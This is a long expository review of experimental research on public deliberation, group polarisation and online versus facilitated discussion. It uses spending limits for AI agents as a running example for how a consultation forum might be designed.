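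Minozzi, Kennedy, Neblo and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, compared all three options in a field experiment on immigration reform. Two Republican senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, agreed to receive a report on their constituents' views but did not join the discussions. The researchers told participants about the report in advance, so they had some reason to take the task seriously.

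The analysis covers 402 people, whom the researchers had assigned at random to one of three conditions:

- **Public discussion (198 people):** participants watched short videos, considered the advantages and drawbacks of six policies, and discussed them by text chat in moderated groups of two to nine. Sessions lasted between 45 minutes and an hour.
- **Individual reflection (102 people):** participants went through the same steps in an online questionnaire, without the chat. Timers stopped them from rushing through the screens.
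- **Information only (102 people):** participants had the same materials but could skip them, as people can with most information online.

Afterwards, everyone answered 41 questions covering nine outcomes, from knowledge of immigration policy to trust in government. Compared with information alone, individual reflection raised the combined score by 3.3 percentage points and public discussion raised it by 5.8 points. The difference between reflection and discussion was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

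Discussion mostly improved people's experience of the session. Those who had talked were more satisfied with it, more enthusiastic about the issue and more likely to report that they had learned something or changed their minds. On a factual quiz, however, reflection raised scores by 7 points and discussion by 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither reduced anger about immigration. People who enjoy a conversation may overestimate how much they learned from it, so these results are weaker evidence for considered opinion than the combined score suggests.

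Another difficulty was that attending a discussion at a fixed time takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire whenever it suits, so the people who completed the discussion condition differed somewhat from the rest. The researchers reweighted the data to balance characteristics such as age, education and political interest, but could not correct for differences they had not measured.

Minozzi and colleagues also looked for the inequality that Sanders had predicted. They found no clear sign that women, non-white participants or people without degrees gained less from discussion than others. But about 81% of the sample had a degree, so the test is weak for people without one. The researchers conclude that discussion may well be worth its cost, but they accept that the cost could still exceed the benefit because the effects are so small.

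### Arguing the other side in Honduras

If discussion improves relations between opponents, it could be because they meet, learn facts, or have to think through one another's reasons. *Why Do Deliberative Discussions Reduce Affective Polarization?* reports an experiment designed to isolate the last of these. The experiment took place in Honduras around the general election of November 2021, after more than a decade of conflict between supporters of the governing National Party and the opposition.

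Of 1,054 people aged 18 to 40 who answered a telephone survey, 607 said they would attend an online session. The researcher randomly assigned these 607 to a discussion or a control session, and 261 attended, 112 of them for a discussion. They didn't know which session they would get, so the two groups were equally willing to attend. This makes them more comparable than the groups in the 2021 climate event, for which NORC recruited deliberators and controls as separate samples.

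Each discussion took place on Zoom and lasted 90 minutes to two hours. The group chose a topic, such as corruption or public services, and the moderator flipped a coin to decide which side of a policy dispute each of two teams would defend. As a result, 65 people prepared arguments for a position they already held and 45 for one they opposed. The teams then presented their arguments to each other and discussed them. Participants had no briefing and no access to experts, so any effect had to come from their own exchanges.

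Immediately afterwards, affective polarisation was about 15% lower among people who had taken part in a discussion than in the control group. Most of this reduction came from those who had argued for the opposing side, who were 22% less polarised than the control group. The reduction among those who had argued for their own side was small and not statistically significant. By the second survey, a few weeks later, the average effect had disappeared. The reduction persisted among people who had argued for the opposing side, but there was some evidence that those who had argued for their own side had become more polarised than the control group, mainly because they had grown fonder of their own camp.

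The National Democratic Institute, which helped to run the experiment, concludes in *The Impacts of Citizen Policy Deliberation and Debate During Contentious Elections* that deliberation alone did not reduce animosity, but arguing for the other side's policies did. The evidence is weaker than this implies, because only 125 of the 261 participants supported either camp and the researcher had not registered the comparison between the two kinds of team in advance.

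In an American experiment, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked 203 people to debate or write about an issue, either from their own side or from the opposite one. Taking the opposite side reduced both animosity towards opponents and polarisation on the issues. Moderators of deliberative polls already encourage participants to voice arguments on either side. The organiser of a forum on AI agents could go further by asking people who want agents to seek approval for every purchase to make the best case for a spending limit, and asking those who prefer a spending limit to make the best case for approval.

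### Whether the effects last

A questionnaire at the end of a weekend cannot show how long the weekend's effects last. Fishkin and colleagues answer "both no and yes" to the question of whether the changes from Dallas were lasting. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, participants moderated their views in the short run but eventually went back to their old ones.

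The deliberators' political behaviour changed for longer. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the deliberators and the control group again about a year later, around the 2020 presidential election. The two groups still differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to the greater political engagement that the weekend stimulated.

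They found something similar after the online climate event. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, they asked participants and the control group which party should control Congress and how important various issues were to their vote. Participants who gave more importance to climate change were more likely to want Democratic control, while the control group showed almost no such link. For crime, which the event had not covered, the link between the issue's importance and party preference was the same in both groups. This suggests that a year later participants were still connecting what they had discussed with how they voted.

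The explanation for these effects is less secure than the effects themselves. To show that deliberation worked through worry, beliefs and knowledge about the climate, the researchers had to assume that nothing unmeasured affected both those factors and people's votes. They also found little evidence that deliberation changed people's party preference through those factors, though it did make climate more important to them.

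The return to old views has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have forgotten the arguments once they were back among their usual friends and news sources. If so, the return does little to discredit the opinions they held on the last day, just as a verdict is not unsound because the jurors can no longer recall the evidence. Alternatively, the friendly atmosphere may have swayed them, and the new opinions may never have been firm. In that case, those opinions were less considered than they looked. Either way, a developer should not assume that a forum's conclusions predict what users will want from an AI agent a year later, since even the forum's own members may have changed their minds again.

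### Whether a forum can speak for people who were not there

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, raised an objection in 2020 that would apply even if every change of opinion lasted. Suppose 30% of the public, and 30% of a random sample, would let an AI agent spend up to a limit without asking. After deliberating, 60% of the sample would allow it. The sample's views no longer match the public's, so many people outside the forum will disagree with its conclusion and may reasonably ask why it should count as theirs.

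Success creates a problem for supporters of mini-publics, because when a forum changes many opinions, its members no longer share the opinions of the people they are supposed to represent. A forum that changes few opinions avoids this problem, but an ordinary survey would have been cheaper.

In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin and his co-authors reply that the forum still represents those who stayed at home, because it shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. This makes the result worth a decision-maker's attention, but it does not show that anyone outside the forum has agreed to anything, and Habermas would have objected to treating an imagined agreement as a real one. Someone who still opposes spending without approval can accept that she might have changed her mind in the forum, and still object that nobody has yet given her the reasons discussed there.

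The co-authors also suggest giving her those reasons through media coverage of the forum and its arguments, but they admit that on highly polarised issues, hearing about other people's deliberation may have little effect. They think the most promising reply is to let far more people deliberate. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Doing this in person would be a vast undertaking and would probably need legislation. With an automated online platform, a mini-public could set the agenda and very large numbers of people could then discuss it.

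So far the evidence for this comes from about a thousand people whom a research institute selected at random. A million participants in rooms of ten would need 100,000 rooms, which software might be able to manage. But if every room chose two questions for the experts, the experts could answer only a tiny fraction of the 200,000 questions. Recruitment would be a harder problem. Random selection gives each room a range of views, but a mass event would depend on volunteers. If most of them came from one side, many rooms would contain only people who already agreed.

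## The case that discussion hardens opinion

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is mainly concerned with discussion among people who already agree. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he argued that discussion usually produces group polarisation. People who mildly favour gun control, for example, will favour it strongly after talking to one another. If he is right, a change of opinion after a forum is not evidence that anyone's opinion has improved.

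Sunstein thought that legal and political theorists had praised deliberation without checking how deliberating groups behave. Social psychologists had been studying this for almost forty years.

### From risky decisions to political attitudes

Around 1960, most psychologists expected a committee to be more cautious than its members. James Stoner tested this in his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. He gave management students twelve problems. In one, a person with a secure job for life considers joining a new company with an uncertain future. The students had to give the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would advise the move. They answered alone, then agreed on a group answer, then answered alone again.

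All but one of the groups chose riskier answers than their members had chosen individually. Among members' private judgements, 39% also shifted towards risk, 16% shifted towards caution, and the rest stayed the same. Other researchers soon replicated this "risky shift", but they also found problems that made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way the members leaned at the start, and groups that began further from the middle moved more.

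In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the pattern was not limited to risk. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, they had about 140 French schoolboys discuss General de Gaulle and Americans. *Group-Induced Extremization*, an early review of such experiments by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that on a scale from −3 to +3, the boys' average opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their average opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

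David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students by racial prejudice and had them discuss race with others like themselves. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them grew from 4.0 to 6.4 points. Students who answered twice without a discussion in between did not shift.

Lamm and colleagues suspected that group averages exaggerated polarisation. In their example, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, and only the last moves, to 0. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2, which looks like polarisation, although nobody has adopted a more extreme view and the members' average distance from the neutral point has fallen from 2.5 to 2. They thought that much of the published evidence consisted of minorities giving way like this. They accepted that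 this could not explain all of the evidence, because in one experiment individual members had become more extreme too.

### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied the question with 63 citizens of Colorado. The title refers to the national day of discussion that Ackerman and Fishkin had proposed. Participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in groups, usually of about six people from the same city, and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples for around fifteen minutes each. They gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

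The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. In a later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress that this was true even of the anonymous answers, so participants were not just going along with the group in public.

The experiment was small and cannot show whether participants had heard good reasons for changing their views, but its main result has held up. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) scored each answer by its distance from the midpoint of a scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme). In groups whose members all started on the same side, the average distance rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. The increase was not significantly smaller among participants an AI system had guided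 through their own reasoning.

### Pooling arguments

The best-supported explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly new arguments for their own side. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing whether an AI agent should be free to spend up to a limit without asking. Each knows three arguments for the proposal that the other two have not thought of. One of Ana's is that constant prompts make people approve things out of habit. All three know the same argument against it, which is that hidden instructions on a website can trick an agent.

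Each person starts with three arguments for and one against, a balance of +2 if all arguments carry equal weight. After they share everything they know, each has nine arguments for and still only one against, a balance of +8. They have all become much more favourable, although nobody has lied, applied pressure or reasoned badly.

Suppose three more people join the group. Each knows three different arguments against the proposal, and all three know the same single argument for it. The first three people know none of these arguments.

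| Who has shared arguments | For | Against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter, before talking | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Three supporters together | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| One opponent, before talking | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Three opponents together | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| All six together | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two separate discussions would leave the supporters and opponents 16 points apart, and a joint discussion would bring all six to the same point. Real groups show a weaker version of this. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates discussed issues in groups of two opposed camps. The camps moved strongly towards each other. The usual polarisation also occurred but was much smaller.

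Participants moved less on familiar topics. Sunstein describes a similar study of six-person groups, each split evenly between two sides. The groups converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on well-known controversies, such as capital punishment. The theory predicts this, because people who have followed a controversy for years have already heard most of the arguments. How freely AI agents may spend money is a new question for most people, so they have many arguments left to hear, and their opinions may move a long way towards whichever side those arguments favour.

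### How reasonable people can mislead one another

Sunstein does not accuse people in like-minded groups of being irrational. Ana has learnt six new arguments, and it would be strange if they had no effect on her. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to treat the arguments she heard as a fair sample of those that exist. Each side in this example has at least ten arguments, and she has heard nine from one side and one from the other only because of who was in the room. To correct for this, she would have to estimate the strength of arguments that nobody has told her.

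A group can also go wrong by counting the same argument more than once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have read the same article and know the same three arguments for the proposal and the same one against. Pooling these arguments should change nothing, because the group still has only three for and one against. But if each person states all four, a listener who treats every statement as a new argument will count nine for and three against. Her balance rises from +2 to +6, although she has heard nothing new.

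Brauer and colleagues (1995) found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they repeated them during a group discussion, and more so when members took up one another's arguments. An organiser could look for this repetition in a transcript by comparing the number of distinct arguments with the number of times people stated them. The organiser could not use the transcript to find arguments that nobody in the room knew.

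People sometimes keep contrary arguments to themselves. Sunstein quotes the psychologist Patricia Wallace, who observed that once a group starts to move in one direction, its members become reluctant to mention facts that would complicate the emerging consensus. In the first example, all three supporters know about hidden instructions, but if each leaves it to the others to mention them, the discussion will contain nine arguments for and none against.

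### Comparison, identity and confidence

Groups can also polarise without exchanging many arguments, which psychologists explain by social comparison. Most people have an idea of how they want to compare with others. Suppose Dana thinks of herself as more careful with money than average. Asked how much freedom an AI agent should have to spend money, she answers 4 out of 10, then learns that the others chose 2 and 3. She has to lower her rating to keep seeing herself as more careful than average, and if several people do this, the group's average falls.

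If concern for reputation causes the shift, people should shift when they learn one another's positions without hearing any reasons. In an early experiment that Sunstein cites, people who only learned others' positions shifted about half as much as people who also had a discussion. He points out that reputation may not be the cause, since Dana could also take the others' ratings as evidence that agents are riskier than she had thought. According to Simply Psychology, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur found in 1977 that groups polarised much more when members heard new and valid arguments for the favoured side than when they only learned where others stood.

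Group identity can make the shift larger. According to self-categorisation theory, people who see themselves as members of a group adjust their opinions to fit its typical position, and they judge what is typical partly by what distinguishes the group from its rivals. A group of consumer advocates thinking about technology companies may therefore settle on a position more cautious than their own average. Sunstein reports that groups polarise more when their members feel they share a common fate, or when the experimenter introduces a rival group, and some evidence suggests that anonymity online adds to the effect. Members who dislike the direction a group is taking may also leave, which reduces disagreement among those who remain.

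Agreement also makes people more confident. Someone might choose 3 instead of 1 because she has not thought much about AI agents and doesn't want to commit. When five others tell her they are wary too, she becomes more certain and moves to 1. Her change is sensible if the five reached their views independently, but they may all have seen the same news story about an agent that emptied somebody's account. Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez found in 1995 that people who talked a decision over with others became more confident in it but did not make better decisions.

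This is why Sunstein is sceptical when activists say that meetings of people with a shared grievance "raise consciousness". The French residents who turned their complaints about public housing into political demands may well have discovered a common problem. But their agreement and certainty would not prove it, because discussion among like-minded people tends to produce both, whether or not they are right.

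### When meeting opponents hardens views

Some evidence indicates that putting both sides in the same room can fail, particularly with people who already hold strong opinions, even though the argument-pool example suggests it as an easy remedy.

One reason is motivated reasoning, in which people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than evidence that suits them. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting results. Both sides reported afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. A balanced briefing could therefore drive participants in a deliberation further apart.

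However, the experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because Lord and colleagues asked people how much they thought their attitudes had changed instead of comparing their attitudes before and after. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of opinions on violent video games, notes that later researchers replicated the reported change but did not find an actual change when they measured attitudes directly. If anything, people had become slightly more moderate.

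In a 2011 study of group deliberation in Poland about the rights of sexual minorities, the communication researcher Magdalena Wojcieszak found that participants with strong opinions tended to move further towards their own side after encountering disagreement, while those with moderate opinions did not. This is hard to reconcile with the Dallas result, where people who started at the extremes moved towards their opponents on all 26 proposals. The subject may explain part of the difference, since people may find it harder to compromise on minority rights than on the minimum wage.

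A year earlier, Wojcieszak had studied members of neo-Nazi and radical environmentalist forums. The members who participated more held more extreme views. This fits Sunstein's theory, but people with extreme views may also be more inclined to participate.

The most cited evidence against bringing political opponents together comes from a 2018 study of Twitter. Christopher Bail and colleagues paid regular Twitter users, both Democrats and Republicans, to follow an automated account for a month that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this change was not statistically significant.

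Participants in this experiment read short messages by prominent partisans, who were mostly writing for their own supporters. They did not deliberate, and nobody had to answer a question or give a reason. The result therefore counts against the idea that exposure to opponents is enough to moderate people, but few supporters of structured deliberation believe that.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises the results of later experiments as mixed. In 2021, Ro'ee Levy reported that Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became a little less hostile to the opposing party, but did not change their political opinions. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources that Facebook users saw during the 2020 US election campaign, and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. These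 findings count against the view that what people read online causes polarisation. They count less strongly against Sunstein's theory of group discussion, since reading a feed is not the same as persuading one another.

Conversation seems to do better than exposure. Aidan Combs, Bail and others reported in 2023 that Republicans and Democrats became less polarised after discussing a divisive issue anonymously, in pairs, on a chat app. In the 2026 experiment on self-reflection, average extremity barely changed in groups with members on both sides, going from 1.92 to 1.96, compared with a rise of about 0.3 in the one-sided groups. Among mixed-group participants who held a discussion without a reflection exercise, it rose by 0.09, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). So the mixed groups avoided most of the hardening but did not become more moderate.

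What an opponent says may matter as much as meeting one. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American partisans talked to an AI chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or agreeing with one from the other party. This might help explain Bail's result, because the accounts he used mostly repeated what a Republican would expect liberals to say. Participants in a small group have more chances to discover that an opponent agrees with them about something, although people may respond differently to a human than to a chatbot.

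### What a balanced forum changes

Supporters of deliberative polls reply that most of this evidence comes from short, unmoderated or like-minded talk. The Colorado groups talked for about fifteen minutes with people who shared their politics, without a balanced briefing or experts to question. The French schoolboys also had to supply their own arguments. Sunstein largely accepts this. In 1999 he acknowledged that Fishkin's groups do not polarise systematically, and he attributed this to the materials, which presented arguments participants might not have raised themselves.

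The research on like-minded groups therefore gives little reason to expect a well-run deliberative poll to make people more extreme. It applies better to cheaper forms of consultation. If a developer opened a discussion board on AI agents to anyone interested, enthusiasts and opponents might gather in separate threads, much as the two Colorado groups met in separate cities. Experimenters have also tested whether rules can keep a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, but a developer who relied on volunteers would first have to get them to follow the rules.

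Balanced materials do not remove every source of bias. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), more than 3,000 citizens sat on over 500 mock juries and decided how much a company should pay in punitive damages. The juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that one side's case is easier to make. Jurors who want a larger sum can say "we need to send a message", but those who want a smaller one have no equally handy phrase.

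A forum on AI agents could have the same problem. "An app emptied my mother's account" is a vivid story, while the benefit of skipping a hundred unnecessary prompts is spread over a hundred days. Participants might become more cautious because the stories favouring caution are more vivid, even if the briefing gave both sides equal space. The same doubt applies to the proposal in Dallas to give every newborn a bond, which lost support in both parties. The objection that the country could not afford it may have been the better argument or only the easier one to make.

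The wording of the question also matters. Sunstein imagines a group whose members favour more job opportunities for women but are sceptical of "feminism". Discussion could make them more supportive if the organiser asks about jobs, and more hostile if the question is about feminism. Similarly, people might lean towards both "companies should protect users from fraud" and "adults should decide how to spend their own money". Discussing the first statement could lead a group to want more approval steps, while discussing the second could lead a similar group to want fewer.

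Sunstein proposes including a range of reasonable views in each group, but he admits that an organiser cannot choose the range without some prior judgement about the issue. Random selection avoids that choice but reproduces the public's existing leaning. If the Collective Intelligence Project's survey is a guide, a random group of ten would include about eight people who want agents to ask first, and most of the arguments they brought would favour caution. The group would represent the public accurately but hear a skewed set of arguments, unless the briefing, the moderator or the experts supplied the opposing arguments that the other two members could not.

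## Whether group composition, facilitation or the online setting decides the outcome

Sunstein and the organisers of deliberative polls largely agree that a balanced forum with a facilitator usually keeps discussion from making people more extreme, but they have not settled which part of the forum has this effect. A developer planning a consultation would want to know which parts are worth paying for, because mixed groups require careful recruitment, facilitators require staff or software, and meeting in person requires travel and a venue.

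### A review of 80 studies

The broadest evidence is the review by Caluwaerts and colleagues. In November 2022 they searched three academic databases for work on group discussion and polarisation, and found 419 different publications. They discarded 346, mostly because these did not examine how one affected the other. They found seven more in the references of the remaining 73. One member recorded the design and result of all 80 studies, and a second checked those from 2016 to 2021.

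The team defined deliberation and polarisation broadly. They counted as deliberation anything from a 40-minute classroom discussion to a citizens' assembly lasting several weekends. Of the 53 studies on opinions, 27 measured group polarisation and 19 measured divergence. Another 24 studies dealt with affective polarisation.

Discussion had some effect on polarisation in 67 of the 80 studies. It increased polarisation in 29 of them and reduced it in 31, and the rest showed no clear direction. Discussion reduced polarisation of feelings (affective polarisation) in 54.2% of the studies that measured it, but reduced polarisation of opinions in only 34% and increased it in 41.5%.

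A near-even split could mean that discussion has no consistent effect, or that it has opposite effects depending on how researchers set it up. To find out, Caluwaerts and colleagues broke the results down by setup. The table leaves out studies that combined two setups or did not report which they used.

| Arrangement | Studies | More polarisation | Less polarisation | No conclusive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
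| Like-minded groups | 11 | 7 (63.6%) | 3 (27.3%) | 1 (9.1%) |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 11 (26.2%) | 23 (54.8%) | 8 (19%) |
| Facilitator | 46 | 11 (23.9%) | 24 (52.2%) | 11 (23.9%) |
| No facilitator | 25 | 14 (56%) | 4 (16%) | 7 (28%) |
| Face to face | 51 | 16 (31.3%) | 21 (41.2%) | 14 (27.5%) |
| Online | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 5 (35.7%) | 3 (21.4%) |

Polarisation increased more than twice as often in studies of like-minded groups as in studies of mixed ones, and more than twice as often without a facilitator as with one. These differences are large, but they come from counting studies, which is a crude method. Suppose two experiments with 40 students each find a slight increase in polarisation, and a poll of 1,000 citizens finds a large decrease. A count would favour polarisation by two to one, even though the poll had far more participants and found a larger change.

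The comparison between online and face-to-face discussion is the weakest, because it rests on only 14 online studies. Six of them found more polarisation and five found less, so the balance would have reversed if one of the six had found the opposite. The 14 also include both live discussions and studies of people reacting to tweets or newspaper articles.

These arrangements also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Political scientists often give mixed groups a facilitator, a briefing and plenty of time, while social psychologists more often study short conversations in small groups. About 59% of the political science studies found less polarisation, compared with 16% of those in social psychology. Some of the apparent benefit of a facilitator may come from the briefing or the extra time. Mixing opponents probably does not explain all of it, since 25 studies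 had no facilitator and only 11 used purely like-minded groups.

Caluwaerts and colleagues also suspect that researchers in each field find it easier to publish what their colleagues expect. Participants may also moderate their views because they sense that a facilitator hopes they will. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one part of the arrangement and keep the others the same.

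### Like-minded groups with and without rules

Political scientists in Finland have come close to doing this in two experiments. In 2012 they changed only the composition of the groups. They surveyed people in the Turku region about immigration, excluded those with moderate views, and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups or to groups of four supporters and four opponents. All 207 participants received the same briefing and rules, and a trained facilitator led each group through a four-hour session.

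The researchers scored attitudes from 0 to 14, with higher scores for people more favourable to immigration. Opponents' scores rose from 4.33 to 6.12 in mixed groups. They also rose by 0.67 points among opponents who talked only to one another, where Sunstein's theory predicts a fall. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, as the theory predicts, but the change was barely significant.

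Discussion may have added little to the 0.67-point rise among like-minded opponents of immigration, because opponents in a control group, who only answered the surveys, also rose, by 0.49 points. The briefing may also have helped to push opinion upwards, since the organisers left out controversial statistics, such as those on crime, that opponents might have wanted to discuss. Still, the like-minded opponents did not become more opposed to immigration, and three weeks later they had risen by 1.1 points in all.

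Individual participants still moved in different directions. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found no difference in socioeconomic, cognitive or affective profile between participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate. An organiser could not have used these characteristics to screen out those who would become more extreme.

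In the other experiment, held in 2014, all the groups were like-minded, and the researchers varied the rules. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of Swedish, a minority language in Finland that Finnish-speaking pupils have to study at school. Each group was either favourable or unfavourable to Swedish. Half of the groups talked freely. The others had rules about listening, respecting one another and giving reasons that others could weigh, which a facilitator enforced. The facilitator also encouraged members to examine their own arguments and to remember that people outside the group might reasonably disagree.

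Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but not in those with rules and a facilitator. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern in an experiment with both face-to-face and online groups. The two publications appear to describe the same project, so they should not count as independent evidence.

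This is better evidence than the review's count because the researchers chose at random which groups had rules. However, Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the facilitator together and did not try to find out which of them mattered, so a developer could not conclude that posting a list of rules at the top of a discussion board would be enough.

A facilitator could help a group consider opposing arguments that its members already know. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three supporters of looser spending rules, knew nine arguments for their view and one against. Asking them what an opponent would say might get them to discuss the one argument against, which all three knew. They still could not discuss the nine other arguments against, because nobody in the room had thought of them. A briefing or an expert would have to supply those.

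### Stanford's like-minded students

Stanford's deliberative polls supply such arguments, and two of them involved mostly liberal students. In *How College Students Can Depolarize*, Khan and Siu analysed 541 current or former college students who discussed 12 proposals on voting, the economy and the climate at a two-day online event in May 2021. About 61% of all participants were Democrats and 7% were Republicans.

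Average opinion moved towards the middle on seven of the 12 proposals, and the change was significant on three: a $15 minimum wage, a regional minimum wage, and electing the president by national popular vote. Opinion became more extreme on a few other voting reforms. Democrats' affective polarisation fell by about four points on a 100-point scale.

Khan and Siu report that 91% of the students moderated on at least one proposal, but this is weak evidence that discussion moderated their views. If each of 12 independent answers had a one-in-five chance of drifting towards the middle by accident, 93% of people would moderate at least once without any discussion.

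Such drift appeared in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of two large online deliberative polls spanning 32 countries, where the answers of people who only took the surveys consistently converged. One likely reason is that some people carelessly choose an extreme answer the first time, and their second answer tends to be closer to the middle. Khan and Siu had no control group, so they could not subtract this drift from the changes they found.

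Winograd and Siu (2022) used a better design in *Depolarizing Through Deliberation in Civics Education*: a split-half experiment, in which two halves of a sample discuss different topics and each serves as a comparison for the other. Mostly liberal high-school students discussed proposals on the economy and health care in 38 groups. Winograd and Siu found no systematic group polarisation, and concluded that deliberation had reduced both affective polarisation and polarisation on the issues.

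The students' opinions also became more moderate on related issues they had not discussed. They may have applied a new habit of considering both sides, or their answers may have drifted towards the middle of the scale, as answers do in surveys.

Both polls are evidence against the idea that a like-minded group must become more extreme. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rules, because neither design isolates rules from the rest of the format. The students were like-minded, but they heard both sides from the briefing and the experts. The Finnish language experiment remains the better test of what rules and a facilitator add.

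### Anonymity and the kinds of online discussion

People often blame online hostility on anonymity. In early theories of deindividuation, people who feel anonymous in a crowd lose sight of themselves as individuals and of their own standards, and may then do things they would normally avoid. In 1995, Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes proposed a different account, the social identity model of deindividuation effects, in which anonymous people still follow standards but may switch from their own to those of a group they identify with. When members cannot see one another, they notice fewer individual differences, so the group's identity influences them more.

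Caluwaerts and colleagues cite this model to explain why online discussion might polarise, but they say it predicts that group norms weaken without physical contact. Reicher and his co-authors predicted that norms would instead be stronger if people have their group membership in mind. Suppose ten critics of AI agents meet under pseudonyms in a text chat called "Consumers against AI agents". The model predicts that they will conform to the group's position more than if they met on video, under their own names, after each had talked about their job and home town. Both discussions take place online, so the model gives no reason to treat online discussion as a single condition.

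It makes more sense to distinguish three forms:

- **Live video:** participants see and hear one another, and usually speak one at a time.
- **Live text:** participants write at the same time, often under pseudonyms, as in Ahn and Min's chats about abortion.
- **Asynchronous threads:** participants read and reply over hours or days. They can ignore a question, and the organiser may not know who has read the opposing arguments.

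The form also affects who takes part. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) point out in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that a live discussion requires everyone to be free at the same time, while a thread requires participants to keep coming back. They also cite earlier research suggesting that identifying participants makes discussion more rational and civil but may discourage some people from joining.

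The chat-app experiment by Combs, Bail and others showed that anonymity does not always harden opinion. Each participant talked to a single opponent, so there was no like-minded group to conform to.

### Online and face to face in direct comparison

In November 2023, Finnish researchers ran a deliberative poll that separated the effects of the medium and the facilitator. They randomly assigned 671 people to discuss four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel, in one of three ways: in person with a human facilitator, by video call with a human facilitator, or on Stanford's online platform with automated facilitation. The format was otherwise the same.

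In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, an account from one of the organisations involved, Lovio reports that opinions shifted in the same direction in all three conditions. Support for legalising cannabis rose, and support for abolishing a diesel tax fell. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund report that people learned and opinions depolarised in every condition, with only slight differences in how much.

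The drift seen in surveys could explain some of the depolarisation. It should be about equal in the three conditions, so it would not hide a large difference between them, but a trial of 671 people could still be too small to detect a slight difference.

Gelauff and colleagues report that a trial of the same platform in Nepal, on agricultural policy, had mostly the same result, although participants used audio without video and had more technical difficulties. This is a useful check because people in many countries use AI models on slow connections. Both the Finnish and Nepalese studies were still under peer review when Gelauff and colleagues described them.

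*We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a British trial in which the innovation foundation Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to workshops on the use of AI in public services. The 36 workshops took place between July and November 2025, half of them online and half in person, with the same facilitators, materials and length. Participants' attitudes to AI became more favourable by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the two formats. People enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75 for the online ones.

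Nesta argues that because it detected this half-point gap in enjoyment, any difference it missed in the other outcomes is probably smaller. That doesn't follow, because it measured those outcomes on different scales, and they may have varied more from person to person. Participants in both formats also rated the quality of deliberation close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. Nesta has an interest in the result because it offers the online platform to clients. It did not report whether participants' opinions converged or diverged.

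These trials weaken the review's tentative suggestion that online discussion polarises more, at least for structured live discussion. They don't show the same for threads, which none of them tested. A developer who opened a comment board on spending limits for AI agents would be using a different medium, and probably doing without the recruitment, briefing and facilitator as well.

Meeting in person may have benefits that these trials did not measure. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the Stanford platform, say they have not been able to reproduce the understanding people build over coffee and shared meals. They also warn that online participants may lack digital skills or a quiet room, and that the ease of joining online may also make it easier to drop out. Stipends for childcare or a better internet connection would help with some of these problems.

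### Automated and human facilitators

The Finnish trial also provides the best evidence on automated facilitation. Two of its three conditions took place online, and one of those used software instead of human facilitators. Herne and Grönlund found that using software instead of people made little difference. According to Lovio, the automated discussions were considerably cheaper.

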